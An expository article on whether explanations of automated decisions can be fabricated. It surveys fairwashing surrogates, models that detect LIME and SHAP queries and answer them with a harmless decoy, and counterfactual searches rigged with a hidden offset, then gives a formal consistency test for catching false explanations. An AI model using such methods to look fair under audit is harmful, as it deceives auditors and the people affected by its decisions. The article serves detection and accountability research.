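# Whether AI explanations can be fabricated, and how to constrain their faithfulness

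## What an explanation of an automated decision claims

An explanation of an automated decision is a statement of why a computer model produced a particular output, such as a loan refusal or a prediction that a defendant is likely to reoffend. The people affected rarely see how the model works. They receive a decision and sometimes a reason for it. Explainable AI is the research field that builds tools for generating these reasons. The provider is whoever runs the model and issues its explanations. An auditor is anyone who checks those explanations, whether a regulator, a researcher or the person affected.

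Some legal systems require decision-makers to give reasons. A US creditor who turns an applicant down must send a notice listing the main reasons, in practice no more than four. The governing rule demands the "actual reasons for denial", but Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, found the requirement loosely defined. Official commentary lets a creditor name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of other applicants, but this comparison does not establish what would have changed the decision. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, issued a circular on how the notice requirement applies to complex algorithms. It withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

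In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. One issue in a Vienna dispute was whether such information was true. A mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy, but the information the firm gave her showed a very good credit standing. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) judgment, the Vienna court saw clear signs that this information was false and observed that a right of access would be useless if firms could supply incorrect information. A court-appointed expert wanted the firm to disclose its formula and a list of scores computed by the same rule in the six months before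 and after the woman's, so that she could check the formula against them.

The Court of Justice held that the provider must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", and that handing over an algorithm is not enough. The court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) adds that it may be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. If the provider claims that the material contains trade secrets, it must give it to a supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

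### A model, and a lender with something to hide

To check explanations, we can treat a model as a function f that takes a list of features, which are facts recorded about a person, and returns a decision. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) add a second function, e, which takes the same input and returns an explanation. The explanation need not reflect how f works, because a provider can compute the decision with one program and the explanation with another.

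Take a lender whose model uses three yes-or-no features. I is 1 if the applicant's income is high, J is 1 if the applicant has been employed for a long time, and M is 1 if the applicant is a man. The model approves if income is high and, in addition, either employment is long or the applicant is a man:

f = I and (J or M)

| Income | Employment | Woman (M = 0) | Man (M = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | long | approved | approved |
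| high | short | rejected (applicant A) | approved |
| low | long | rejected | rejected |
| low | short | rejected (applicant B) | rejected |

Applicant A has a high income and short employment, so her input is (I=1, J=0, M=0). Applicant B has a low income and short employment: (I=0, J=0, M=0). Both are women, and the model rejects both. The lender wants to hide the role of M. It may fear prosecution, since many jurisdictions forbid lending decisions based on sex. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) lists other motives for hiding the role of any feature: keeping a business secret from competitors, stopping customers from gaming the model, and avoiding bad press.

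### Attributions and counterfactuals

A feature attribution gives each feature a score for how much it contributed to the output. For applicant A, we would expect a positive score for her income and negative scores for her short employment and being a woman.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a widely used method for computing such scores. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original input. The linear model is a surrogate, a simpler model built to imitate another and explain it, and its coefficients are the scores. They describe the original model's behaviour only for inputs similar to that one. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94%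 accuracy, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which scores each feature so that the scores plus the model's average output equal its output for this input. SHAP starts with every feature unknown and reveals them one at a time. At each step, it fills in the unknown features with values from other inputs and averages the resulting outputs. Suppose the eight kinds of applicant in the table are equally common. With nothing known about A, the expected approval rate is 3/8. Her high income raises it to 3/4, her short employment lowers it to 1/2, and being a woman lowers it to 0. In this order, income scores +3/8, employment −1/4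 and gender −1/2. If gender is revealed before employment, their two scores swap, so SHAP averages each feature's scores over all orders, using the weights in Lloyd Shapley's formula from game theory.

Both methods need many queries. Ribeiro and colleagues cite 5,000 altered inputs for a single explanation in a timing example. Le Merrer and Trédan point out that this suits a company inspecting its own model far better than a remote customer. The customer normally receives the scores from the provider instead of computing them.

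A counterfactual explanation instead gives a changed input, close to the original, for which the model decides otherwise. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it as a way to give people reasons without disclosing the model. In their example, an applicant refused a loan on an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured it. Under their definition, the decision would have been different if the named variables had taken new values and "all other variables had remained constant". Ideally, the values change as little as possible. One decision can have several counterfactuals. Applicant A has two that change a single feature, since the model would have approved her if she had long employment or if she were a man. Applicant B has no single-feature counterfactual, because she would need a high income together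 with either long employment or a different gender.

Barocas and colleagues object that changing one feature in real life can change others. Someone who raises her income by changing jobs also resets her length of employment, so the lender may reject her again. This is a fair objection to counterfactuals as advice, but it does not affect whether they are true of the model. An auditor can test that by checking what f returns for the changed input.

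### Relevance, faithfulness and plausibility

Attributions and counterfactuals both presuppose some idea of what it means for a feature to matter. The useful definition here is causal. A feature is relevant if changing it, with the others held fixed, can change the output. Le Merrer and Trédan use the negative form as their test of a legitimate model. A model does not rely on a feature if changing that feature never changes the decision, whatever values the other features have. The lender's model fails this test for M because changing M changes the decision in one row of the table, high income with short employment. Changing M alone would have reversed A's decision but not B's, although changing M and I together would have reversed B's.

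A correlation between a feature and a model's decisions does not show that the feature affects them. Imagine a second lender who approves applicants only on high income and long employment, in a town where men tend to have held their jobs longer. Approvals would correlate with being a man, yet changing an applicant's recorded gender would not change any decision. Whether the lender's rule is fair is a separate question. Finding that a model encodes information about a feature is not enough either. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) stress in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* that a model can encode many features and use only some of them when it decides.

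An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model's output depended on, and plausible if people find it convincing. The distinction is older than Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), but later work relies on their formulation. They warn against confusing faithfulness with plausibility, and describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is convincing but wrong may be the worst case, since the judge has no reason to doubt it.

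People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings of explanations measure plausibility, because someone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Usefulness is not good evidence of faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

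Jacovi and Goldberg also think that perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, because an explanation approximates the model and so loses information. They would rather measure degrees of faithfulness. To decide which inaccuracies are tolerable, Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, adopts a view from the philosophy of science that a simplification is acceptable if it distorts only what makes no difference to the result. The London Underground map, for example, distorts the layout of the tunnels, but nobody calls it deceptive. She contrasts it with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution that treated deposits from roads as spreading only 5 km while those from farms travelled much further, and so overstated the farms' share of the pollution. By Sullivan's standard, the lender could arguably leave gender out when explaining B's rejection, since the model would also have rejected a man with her income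 and employment, but it could not do so when explaining A's, because gender made a difference there.

### Three ways to mislead

A provider may lie. The lender could falsely tell A that gender plays no part and that it rejects everyone with short employment. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, 2020) distinguishes two types of deliberate fabrication. In omission, the provider takes a genuine attribution and sets the score of a sensitive feature to zero. In obfuscation, it distorts all the scores, for instance to stop competitors from reconstructing the model. The paper also mentions a bank employee who refuses a loan to someone she dislikes, blames the model and makes up an explanation to match.

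An explanation can also give false reasons without anyone lying. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator, trained on explanations written by people, that attaches a sentence to each of a model's decisions. Its training rewards sentences that resemble human ones, and nothing ties them to the model. If the lender had such a generator, it might produce a letter telling B that she would have been approved with a higher income. Rejection letters contain that sort of statement, but this one is false because a high income alone would put B exactly where A is. The explanation is as much a fabrication as the lie to A, but it arises because the system's explanations are not tied to its reasons.

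Selective explanations are true but incomplete. The lender can tell A only that long employment would have got her the loan. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. Bob's model rejects Alice, and he tells her that €10,000 more income and two more years of work would have changed the outcome. She gets the raise, reapplies two years later and succeeds. She never learns that the model would also have accepted her first application if she had been a man. What Bob told her was correct, and her own experience confirmed it. This differs from omission in Schneider and colleagues' sense, because a score of zero for gender is a false statement about the model, whereas a counterfactual that does not mention gender makes no statement about it.

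### What an auditor may have to work with

How much of this an auditor can uncover depends on access, which comes in several forms.

- One explanation. The recipient can check that it fits her own data and that it agrees with the decision she received. She cannot check, as Le Merrer and Trédan observe, that the same reason leads to the same decision for other people.
- Many explanations. Recipients can pool their letters, or a journalist can collect them. Hinns and colleagues treat this as the weakest position from which anyone might look for selective disclosure.
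- Query access, the ability to submit inputs and see outputs without seeing the model's internals. Anti-discrimination groups have long done something similar at nightclub doors, sending people who differ only in, say, skin colour and comparing what the bouncer decides.
- The explanation code, meaning the program that generates explanations and picks which one to issue. An auditor can rerun it, though the provider may have tried other settings and kept quiet about them.
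- The internals: the model's numerical parameters, called weights, and the intermediate values it computes.

These forms of access can't be strictly ranked, since an auditor might have the explanation code but be unable to see the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the terms black-box for query access, white-box for full access to the internals, grey-box for anything in between, and outside-the-box for access to code, documents and training data.

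*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access should be the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the system being examined. It describes the results of queries as guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That guarantee holds only if the provider runs the same model for the auditor as for everyone else. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's output on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

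Applicants can't easily expose the lender's rule from their letters alone. If the letters mention only income and employment, A and B can compare them and find no contradiction. Every woman who has ever applied could do the same, because for women the model gives the same decisions as the innocent rule "high income and long employment". The two rules differ in only one cell of the table, men with a high income and short employment, whom the lender approves and the innocent rule would reject. A, B or an auditor needs to find such a case, or get the lender to commit to a statement that such a case contradicts.

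## How false explanations are produced

A provider with something to hide can interfere with the training data, the model, or the step that generates explanations from the finished model, as Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou set out in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*. Whoever issues the explanations may control only that last step, because another firm may own the model. Lying about one decision takes little skill, and Le Merrer and Trédan showed that a provider can always craft an explanation of a single decision that hides a discriminatory feature. Keeping a false explanation consistent with thousands of decisions is harder, as is making an auditor's own software generate it. Researchers worked out how to do both between 2019 and 2021, and later attacks and defences build on those methods.

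### A fairer model that stands in for the real one

A provider can explain a complicated model by publishing a surrogate. The surrogate's fidelity is the share of decisions on which it agrees with the original. Our lender could publish the rule "approve applicants with high income and long employment". If the eight kinds of applicant are equally common, this rule agrees with the real model on seven of them, so its fidelity is 87.5%. The real model approves half of the men and a quarter of the women, while the published rule approves a quarter of each. An auditor who examined only the published rule would conclude that the lender treats men and women alike.

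Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, automated this trick with a program called LaundryML. It starts from a group of people who have demanded an explanation. The provider runs its model on each of them and records the decisions. LaundryML then looks for short lists of if-then rules that reproduce those decisions, preferring lists with a low value of

(1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λ × K

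Error is the share of decisions that the list gets wrong. Unfairness is the gap between two groups, such as men and women, in how often the list gives the favourable output. K is the number of rules and λ is the penalty for each one. The provider sets β between 0 and 1, and a higher β gives more weight to looking fair. LaundryML returns many candidate lists (50 per setting in the experiments), and the provider picks the most convenient one.

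Aïvodji and colleagues tried this on two random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. One used US census records from 1994 to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and the other used records of Florida offenders to predict whether someone will reoffend within two years. For each forest, they chose the rule list with the highest fidelity among those that were at most half as unfair as it was.

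On the census data, the gap between men and women fell from 0.13 to 0.058, and the rules matched 90.8% of the forest's decisions. FairML, an auditing tool that ranks features by influence, placed gender second in the forest and last in the rule list. On the Florida data, the gap between racial groups fell from 0.17 to 0.080, but the rules matched only 74.8% of the decisions. Anyone who compared those rules with the actual decisions would find that they disagreed about one time in four, which would be grounds for suspicion.

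Explaining one decision at a time was easier. LaundryML was tested on 2,634 women whom the forest had rejected and whose neighbors in the data showed a gender gap above 0.05. For each woman, it took the most similar tenth of the group and searched for rules that gave her the same decision while treating men and women in that tenth alike. With β at 0.9, it found rules with no measurable unfairness for all of them. This test was lenient because the chosen rules had to agree with the forest only about the woman in question.

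High fidelity is weak evidence that a surrogate is honest, even when the surrogate is tested on people outside the group of complainants it was tailored to. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) tested this on four datasets. The surrogates included logistic regressions, which add up weighted features. Versions less than half as unfair as the original model matched more than 92% of its decisions on the census data, 96% on a Portuguese bank's marketing records, 90% on Taiwanese credit card defaults and 81% on the Florida data. The credit card result means little, because the original models there had unfairness gaps of at most 0.04. Fidelity was about the same for people outside the original group. It also held up in many cases when the researchers swapped in a different model, as a provider does when it updates its system. One surrogate matched 95%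 of a neural network's decisions and between 93% and 95% of those of three other models.

A false explanation can match a model's decisions because features overlap. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proved that a surrogate can have perfect fidelity without using the feature that drives the model. Suppose a model approves people when a forbidden feature is positive, and a permitted feature always has the same value in this population. A rule based on the permitted feature then gives everyone the same decision as the model.

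They also cover cases where the overlap is imperfect. Let r be the error of the best model that imitates the original without the forbidden features, and let s be the extra error from keeping those features out of a simple explanation of that imitation. Then some presentable surrogate has an error at most 2r + s above that of the best unrestricted surrogate. If postcodes predict race well, r and s can both be small.

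Comparing fidelity between groups is a better check than measuring overall fidelity. Our lender's published rule matches every decision about women but only three in four about men, which indicates that the concealed cases are among the men. However, as Hinns and colleagues note, some divergence between groups is inevitable whenever a surrogate is imperfect, and detection methods cannot completely eliminate fairwashing.

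To use this method, the provider needs only data and the ability to run its model, which it leaves unchanged. The surrogate distorts the general account of how the model works, as well as any feature attributions or counterfactuals the provider computes from the surrogate. The provider could therefore still deceive someone who demands a counterfactual if it can choose which one to give, such as the true one about applicant A's employment. An auditor who can query the real model would detect the deception by changing only A's gender.

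### Models that behave well only under examination

An auditor can avoid the provider's surrogate by running LIME or SHAP on the model directly. Both methods query the model on artificial inputs, many of which don't resemble any real person, such as a nineteen-year-old with thirty years of employment. A provider can build a model that detects these inputs and treats them differently.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, describe the construction, which dates from 2019. The deployed model e has two parts:

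e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here f is the biased model and ψ is a harmless one. The provider trains a classifier to distinguish real records from altered copies like those LIME makes. Real applicants get their decisions from f, but many of LIME's queries go to ψ, so LIME's scores describe the harmless model.

They tested this on COMPAS, a dataset of Florida defendants, with a model f that predicted reoffending from race alone. The harmless model used one or two invented features that had no correlation with race. In every case, LIME attributed importance to the invented features instead of race, but the disguised model still made the same predictions about real defendants as f.

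The provider must control the deployed model and know how the auditor's software alters its inputs, because LIME and SHAP need separate versions of the disguise. The disguise causes an honest auditor to compute a false attribution, which a surrogate cannot do.

Counterfactual tests would probably expose this disguise, although Slack and colleagues did not try them. If an auditor changes only the race in a real defendant's record, the result usually still looks real, so the biased model f would make the prediction, and the prediction would flip. Likewise, changing applicant A's gender produces the record of an ordinary male applicant. The disguise might hold if the altered record looked odd, for instance by describing a man with the title "Mrs".

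Recent defences avoid artificial inputs. *AXE*, a score from *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025), tests whether an explanation's highest-ranked features are enough to predict the model's outputs. It looks up the most similar real cases, so it never triggers the hidden harmless model. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) replicated the attack and found that AXE always scored the correct explanation above the manipulated ones. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) presents a new explanation method as invulnerable to the same attack, which it tried on the three datasets from the original work.

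These tests used fairly easy targets. The models in the *Rule of Thumb* experiments were single if-statements about race or gender. The decoys were invented features on two of the three datasets and a combination of other inputs on the third. Checking real cases quickly shows that an invented feature unrelated to race does not predict the decisions of a model that decides by race. A decoy that closely tracked race would be much harder to catch, for the reason Lakkaraju and Bastani identified.

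In a newer attack, described in *Crushing the Evidence*, Kumar and Kasyap (2026) trained models on four datasets to keep the hidden feature's attribution close to zero. The models did not treat artificial inputs separately, so they evaded a defence that looks for anomalous behaviour.

A provider may not need to train a deceptive model to produce a false explanation. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) considers a provider who gives an auditor a model and data that the provider has already prepared. The auditor can query the model and run SHAP but can't redo the preparation. The paper shows on US census income data that the provider can lower the importance SHAP assigns to race by changing how the data group people by race. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025), the provider manipulates the dataset it gives to a fairness auditor, which alters the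 evidence about outcomes rather than the explanations. The paper also examines statistical tests for detecting this manipulation.

### Counterfactuals that look even-handed

Wachter and colleagues' method finds a counterfactual by searching for it. The search starts from the applicant's own data and moves in small steps towards lower values of

λ(f(x′) − 1)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's data, x′ is the changed version and f(x′) is the model's estimated probability of a favourable outcome. The first term is small when the model would approve x′, and the second is small when x′ is close to x. The number λ sets their relative weight. Such a search stops at a local minimum even if a lower one lies nearby, so its starting point can determine its result.

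Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained models to exploit this weakness. They imagine an auditor who measures how far each counterfactual is from the person's real data and compares the average distance for two groups. If men and women need changes of similar size to get a loan, the model looks fair. To pass this audit while offering men a much easier route, the provider adds a small, fixed change, δ, to a man's data before the search for a counterfactual begins. In the paper's illustration, δ alters his age by half a year.

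Training has two stages. In the first, the provider adjusts the model and δ together to meet three aims: accurate predictions, a small δ, and approval for rejected members of the favoured group once δ is added. In the second stage, δ stays fixed and the provider adjusts only the model, so as to reduce the sum of

- the prediction error
- the average cost for the favoured group when the search starts from the data with δ added
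- the squared difference between the two groups' average costs when it starts from their real data

The last term fools the auditor. To carry out this stage, the provider has to know how each counterfactual would shift if the model changed slightly. Slack and colleagues derive this from the formula for the search, so the provider can treat the search program as a black box.

They tested the method on Communities and Crime, a dataset of 99 demographic and economic features of US communities, where the model predicts whether a community has violent crime. The favourable output was low risk, and the protected group was majority-Black communities. They trained a separate neural network against each of four search methods: Wachter and colleagues' original, a variant that favours changing fewer features, a method that uses typical examples (prototypes) to steer towards realistic data, and DiCE,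 a program that returns several counterfactuals at once.

| Search method | Cost, protected group | Cost, other group | Cost, other group with δ | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 | 20.1× |
| Fewer features | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 | 2.3× |
| Prototypes | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 | 2.6× |
| DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 | 4.5× |

The attack worked best on Wachter's method. The two groups' costs differed by only about 1% before the provider added δ, but adding it cut the favoured group's cost by a factor of twenty. The attack hid the disparity less well with DiCE, where majority-Black communities faced costs about 16% higher even without δ, which an auditor might notice. An unmanipulated network was 81.2% accurate, and the manipulated ones were 77.9% to 81.1% accurate. The attack was weaker on a German loan dataset, which Slack and colleagues attribute to the dataset's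 small number of usable features (seven).

Each counterfactual the search returns here is true, because the model would give the favourable output for the changed data. But the counterfactual falsely implies that the person needs a change that large. An auditor who only submitted the changed data to the model would confirm the counterfactual and miss the deception.

Varying the search is a better defence. When the search started from the person's data plus random noise, the provider could shrink the change required of the favoured group by a factor of only 1.2, and the manipulated model's accuracy dropped to 75.3%. Starting from the average of the favourably classified cases barely helped, because the provider could still shrink the change by a factor of 16.9. Letting the search change fewer features or using a smaller network also weakened the attack.

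The provider must be able to train the model, know which search method the auditor uses and add δ to people's data before searching. Slack and colleagues leave open whether a model trained against one method would fool another, and their attack covers only searches that improve a candidate step by step. A provider that issues the counterfactuals itself can more simply give true but selective ones. Goethals and colleagues point out that DiCE takes a list of the features it may change, and that removing sensitive features from the list guarantees that no counterfactual will reveal discrimination.

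In their companion paper, Slack and colleagues attack both feature attributions and counterfactual explanations, but with different models. The race-based rule fooled LIME on COMPAS, and the neural networks fooled counterfactual searches on Communities and Crime. They did not run LIME on the networks or a counterfactual search on the rule, so they did not test whether a model manipulated to fool counterfactual searches would also fool feature attribution methods.

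The first attack hides a model's use of race, while the second hides how much easier the provider can make it for one group to reverse a decision. The second attack doesn't train the network to lower any feature's attribution, so LIME could still reveal that a network relies on race. An auditor who asks for both types of explanation makes the provider's task harder, but the paper does not rule out a model that fools both.

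### Whether people are taken in

False explanations matter only if people believe them. Lakkaraju and Bastani studied this with law students who were at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions. They first asked 47 students which of 37 features a bail model should and should not use. The students mainly objected to race and gender, and they most wanted the model to use earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court.

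The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring both features that the students wanted. They trained it on records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail, and wrote it as a set of readable rules so that they could also show it to students directly. They produced three surrogates with nearly equal fidelity, between 97.3% and 98.9%, so that any difference in trust would come from the features each one mentioned. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one surrogate and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

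| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | included | left out | 9.1% |
| First surrogate | left out | left out | 70% |
| Second surrogate | included | included | 10% |
| Third surrogate | left out | included | 88% |

Most of the effect came from leaving out race and gender, and the students' written reasons supported this. The researchers had told everyone beforehand that the explanations described correlations, not causes, but the effect still occurred. Each group had only around ten students, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap between roughly one in ten and eight in ten is too wide for a few unusual students to explain.

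Schneider and colleagues ran a larger but less telling experiment. They recruited 200 people online to judge a program that classified film reviews as positive or negative and highlighted words to explain each classification. For some reviews, they reversed the program's classification and highlighted words that supported the wrong answer. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the classification was correct. The researchers excluded people who had answered too quickly or had always given the same answer, which left 140 participants and 3,500 answers. Average agreement was 3.74 for honest cases and 3.58 for deceptive ones, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.008).

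It is rather surprising that participants readily accepted reversed classifications, because they could read each review and judge it themselves. A rejected loan applicant can't check a lender's model this way. But no participants saw classifications without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much the highlighted words contributed to this acceptance. Some participants may just have been inattentive.

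Software sometimes did better. Schneider and colleagues trained neural networks on labelled examples to recognise deceptive explanations. The networks exceeded 90% accuracy when the distortion was strong enough, but rarely reached 60% when it was very slight. Guessing would give 50%. Labelling the examples is demanding because someone must already know which explanations are deceptive.

The other approach needs no labels. It trains many imitations of the provider's model on its reported decisions, explains the imitations honestly, and checks whether the provider's explanations are unusually different from these. This also worked only when the provider's explanations were distorted beyond a certain level, and it requires a reasonable guess about what kind of model the provider uses.

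Lakkaraju and Bastani let the six remaining students explore different explanations of the bail model, using a tool that can show, for example, how the model treats defendants of different races or genders. Only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish how well this works, but the result fits the main experiment, in which most students who saw an explanation without race or gender trusted the model.

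## Checking a counterfactual and a stated reason against each other

Each law student in the bail experiment judged a single explanation. Someone who receives two statements about the same decision can also check whether they contradict each other. Suppose the lender writes to applicant A that her income alone was enough for the refusal, and also that longer employment would have got her the loan. If the first statement is true, longer employment could not have changed the decision. At least one statement is therefore false, and A can work this out from the letter without access to the model.

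Formal explainability, which derives explanations from a model by logical proof, gives the exact conditions under which a counterfactual and a stated reason contradict each other. We can also use these conditions to work out which fabricated explanations the comparison would miss.

### Sufficient reasons and minimal change sets

The applicant's input is v, and the decision she received is f(v). A set X of features is sufficient if every input that matches v on the features in X receives the decision f(v). A sufficient reason is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if we remove any feature.

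A set Y is a change set if at least one input that matches v on all the features outside Y receives a different decision. A minimal change set is one from which we cannot remove any feature without losing this possibility. In symbols:

X is sufficient: for every x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then f(x) = f(v)

Y is a change set: for some x, xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and f(x) ≠ f(v)

Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, describes sufficient reasons as answers to "Why?" and minimal change sets as answers to "Why not?". The features that any true counterfactual alters form a change set, which doesn't include their new values. Change sets are only one way to make the idea of a counterfactual precise. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists several properties we might want from a method of generating counterfactuals and proves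 that no method can have them all.

A sufficient set stays sufficient when we add features, because fewer inputs then match v, and a change set stays a change set because more inputs become available. We can therefore test whether either kind of set is minimal just by removing each feature on its own. A minimal set doesn't always have the fewest features, as applicant B's sufficient reasons show.

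| Applicant | Minimal change sets | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|
| A: high income, short employment, woman | {J}, {M} | {J, M} |
| B: low income, short employment, woman | {I, J}, {I, M} | {I}, {J, M} |

The minimal change sets match the two applicants' counterfactuals. A's short employment and gender together are a sufficient reason for rejection, since they guarantee it at any income, but neither is sufficient alone. B's low income is a sufficient reason by itself, and so is the combination of short employment and being a woman.

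### Why each list determines the other

A hitting set of a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set. It is minimal if removing any member would stop it from being a hitting set. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that the sufficient reasons for a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its minimal change sets, and that the minimal change sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons. B's minimal change sets are {I, J} and {I, M}. Their minimal hitting sets are {I} and {J, M}, which are her two sufficient reasons.

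Their proof is short because it relies on a theorem from Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faulty systems. The statements "the input has these values" and "the model decides otherwise" cannot all hold at once. The smallest groups of values that produce the conflict are the sufficient reasons, and the smallest groups whose removal resolves it are the minimal change sets. We can also prove the theorem directly:

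1. A set X is sufficient exactly when the features outside it do not form a change set. Consider all the inputs that match v on X. If they all receive the decision f(v), X is sufficient. If one of them receives a different decision, it differs from v only outside X, so the features outside X form a change set.
2. A sufficient set X shares a feature with every change set Y. Otherwise Y would lie entirely outside X. The features outside X would then contain a change set and would be one themselves, which step 1 rules out.
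3. Any set X that shares a feature with every change set is sufficient. The features outside X share nothing with X, so they cannot form a change set, and by step 1 X is sufficient.
4. The sufficient sets are therefore the hitting sets of the change sets. Hitting the minimal change sets is enough, because every change set contains a minimal one. The sufficient sets that we cannot shrink are the hitting sets that we cannot shrink, which proves the first half of the theorem.
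5. For the reverse, step 1 also means that Y is a change set exactly when the features outside it are not sufficient. Repeating steps 2 to 4 with the two kinds of set exchanged proves the second half.

The theorem assumes that both kinds of statement cover the same possible inputs. A lender might intend its sufficient reason to cover only realistic applicants, but offer a counterfactual that describes an unrealistic one. Both statements could then be true even if they shared no feature. An auditor should therefore ask which inputs the lender's sufficient reason covers.

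Ignatiev and colleagues add a restriction for models with more than two outcomes. If the lender could also offer a smaller loan, the theorem would concern changes from rejection to any other outcome, so a complete list of ways to get the full loan would not be enough to determine the sufficient reasons.

### A check that needs no queries

Step 2 of the proof shows that a claimed sufficient reason and a claimed change set cannot both be true if they have no feature in common. We can use this as a test for every kind of model, and neither set has to be minimal.

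A contradiction does not show which statement is false, but an auditor can test the counterfactual with one query. In the opening example, the auditor can submit A's data with long employment, (1,1,0). The model approves it, so the counterfactual is true and the claim about income is false. If the model had rejected it, the counterfactual would have been false, and the claim about income could still have been true or false.

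Passing the test proves much less, because whenever the two sets share a feature, we can invent a model that makes both statements true. This model gives the original decision to everyone who matches v on all of X and the opposite decision to everyone else. X is then sufficient, and changing the shared feature reverses the decision. An auditor who suspects that a passing pair was fabricated this way needs a query to the real model, another person's decision, or a further statement from the provider.

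Three pairs of statements that the lender could make to A show the range of outcomes:

| Stated reason | Stated counterfactual | Common feature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Longer employment | None | Contradictory |
| Short employment | Longer employment | Employment | Consistent, but the reason is false |
| Short employment and being a woman | Longer employment | Employment | Both true |

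A dishonest lender would do best with the second pair, because a lender that really used the innocent rule "high income and long employment" would give A the same letter. Querying the model with (1,0,1), which is A's data with only the gender changed, exposes the lie. The model approves this man despite his short employment, so short employment did not guarantee rejection. Marques-Silva criticises popular explanation methods for producing explanations like this, which fit both a declined loan application and an approved one.

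Only the third pair in the table is truthful, and it mentions gender. The counterfactual about employment is true and omits gender, but A's only sufficient reason includes it. Ignatiev and colleagues note that, in general, a feature that can reverse a decision by itself belongs to every sufficient reason for that decision. So if an auditor finds that changing A's gender alone reverses her rejection, the auditor can ask the lender for any sufficient reason, and the lender must either mention gender or lie.

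The lender could instead tell A that her high income and short employment were together a sufficient reason for rejecting her, and that gender played no part. This is consistent with the counterfactual about employment. But a sufficient reason contains no redundant features, so if high income is part of it, the model must approve someone with short employment and a low income. If gender plays no part, the model must approve a woman of that description. B is such a woman and the model rejected her, so A and B can expose the lie by comparing letters.

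### Applicant B and the value of complete lists

B is easier to mislead. The lender can tell her that her low income was enough for rejection, and that she would have got the loan with a high income and long employment. Both statements mention income, and neither mentions gender. Queries cannot refute them because they are true. Queries would reveal that the lender was hiding something only if the auditor tried a different change, such as a high income and a different gender.

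B has this problem because no change to a single feature would reverse her rejection. Her sufficient reasons may therefore have no feature in common, and the lender can choose the one that omits gender. Asking for one counterfactual and one sufficient reason limits what the lender can tell A far more than what it can tell B.

Complete lists remove this choice. Marques-Silva notes that, by the theorem, a feature belongs to some sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some minimal change set. Such a feature is called relevant to the decision. Either complete list therefore names every relevant feature, and both of B's lists include gender. A feature the model uses can still be irrelevant to a particular decision. The lender's model uses income, but income is not relevant to A's rejection because no change to it helps to reverse that decision, even though SHAP still gives it a score.

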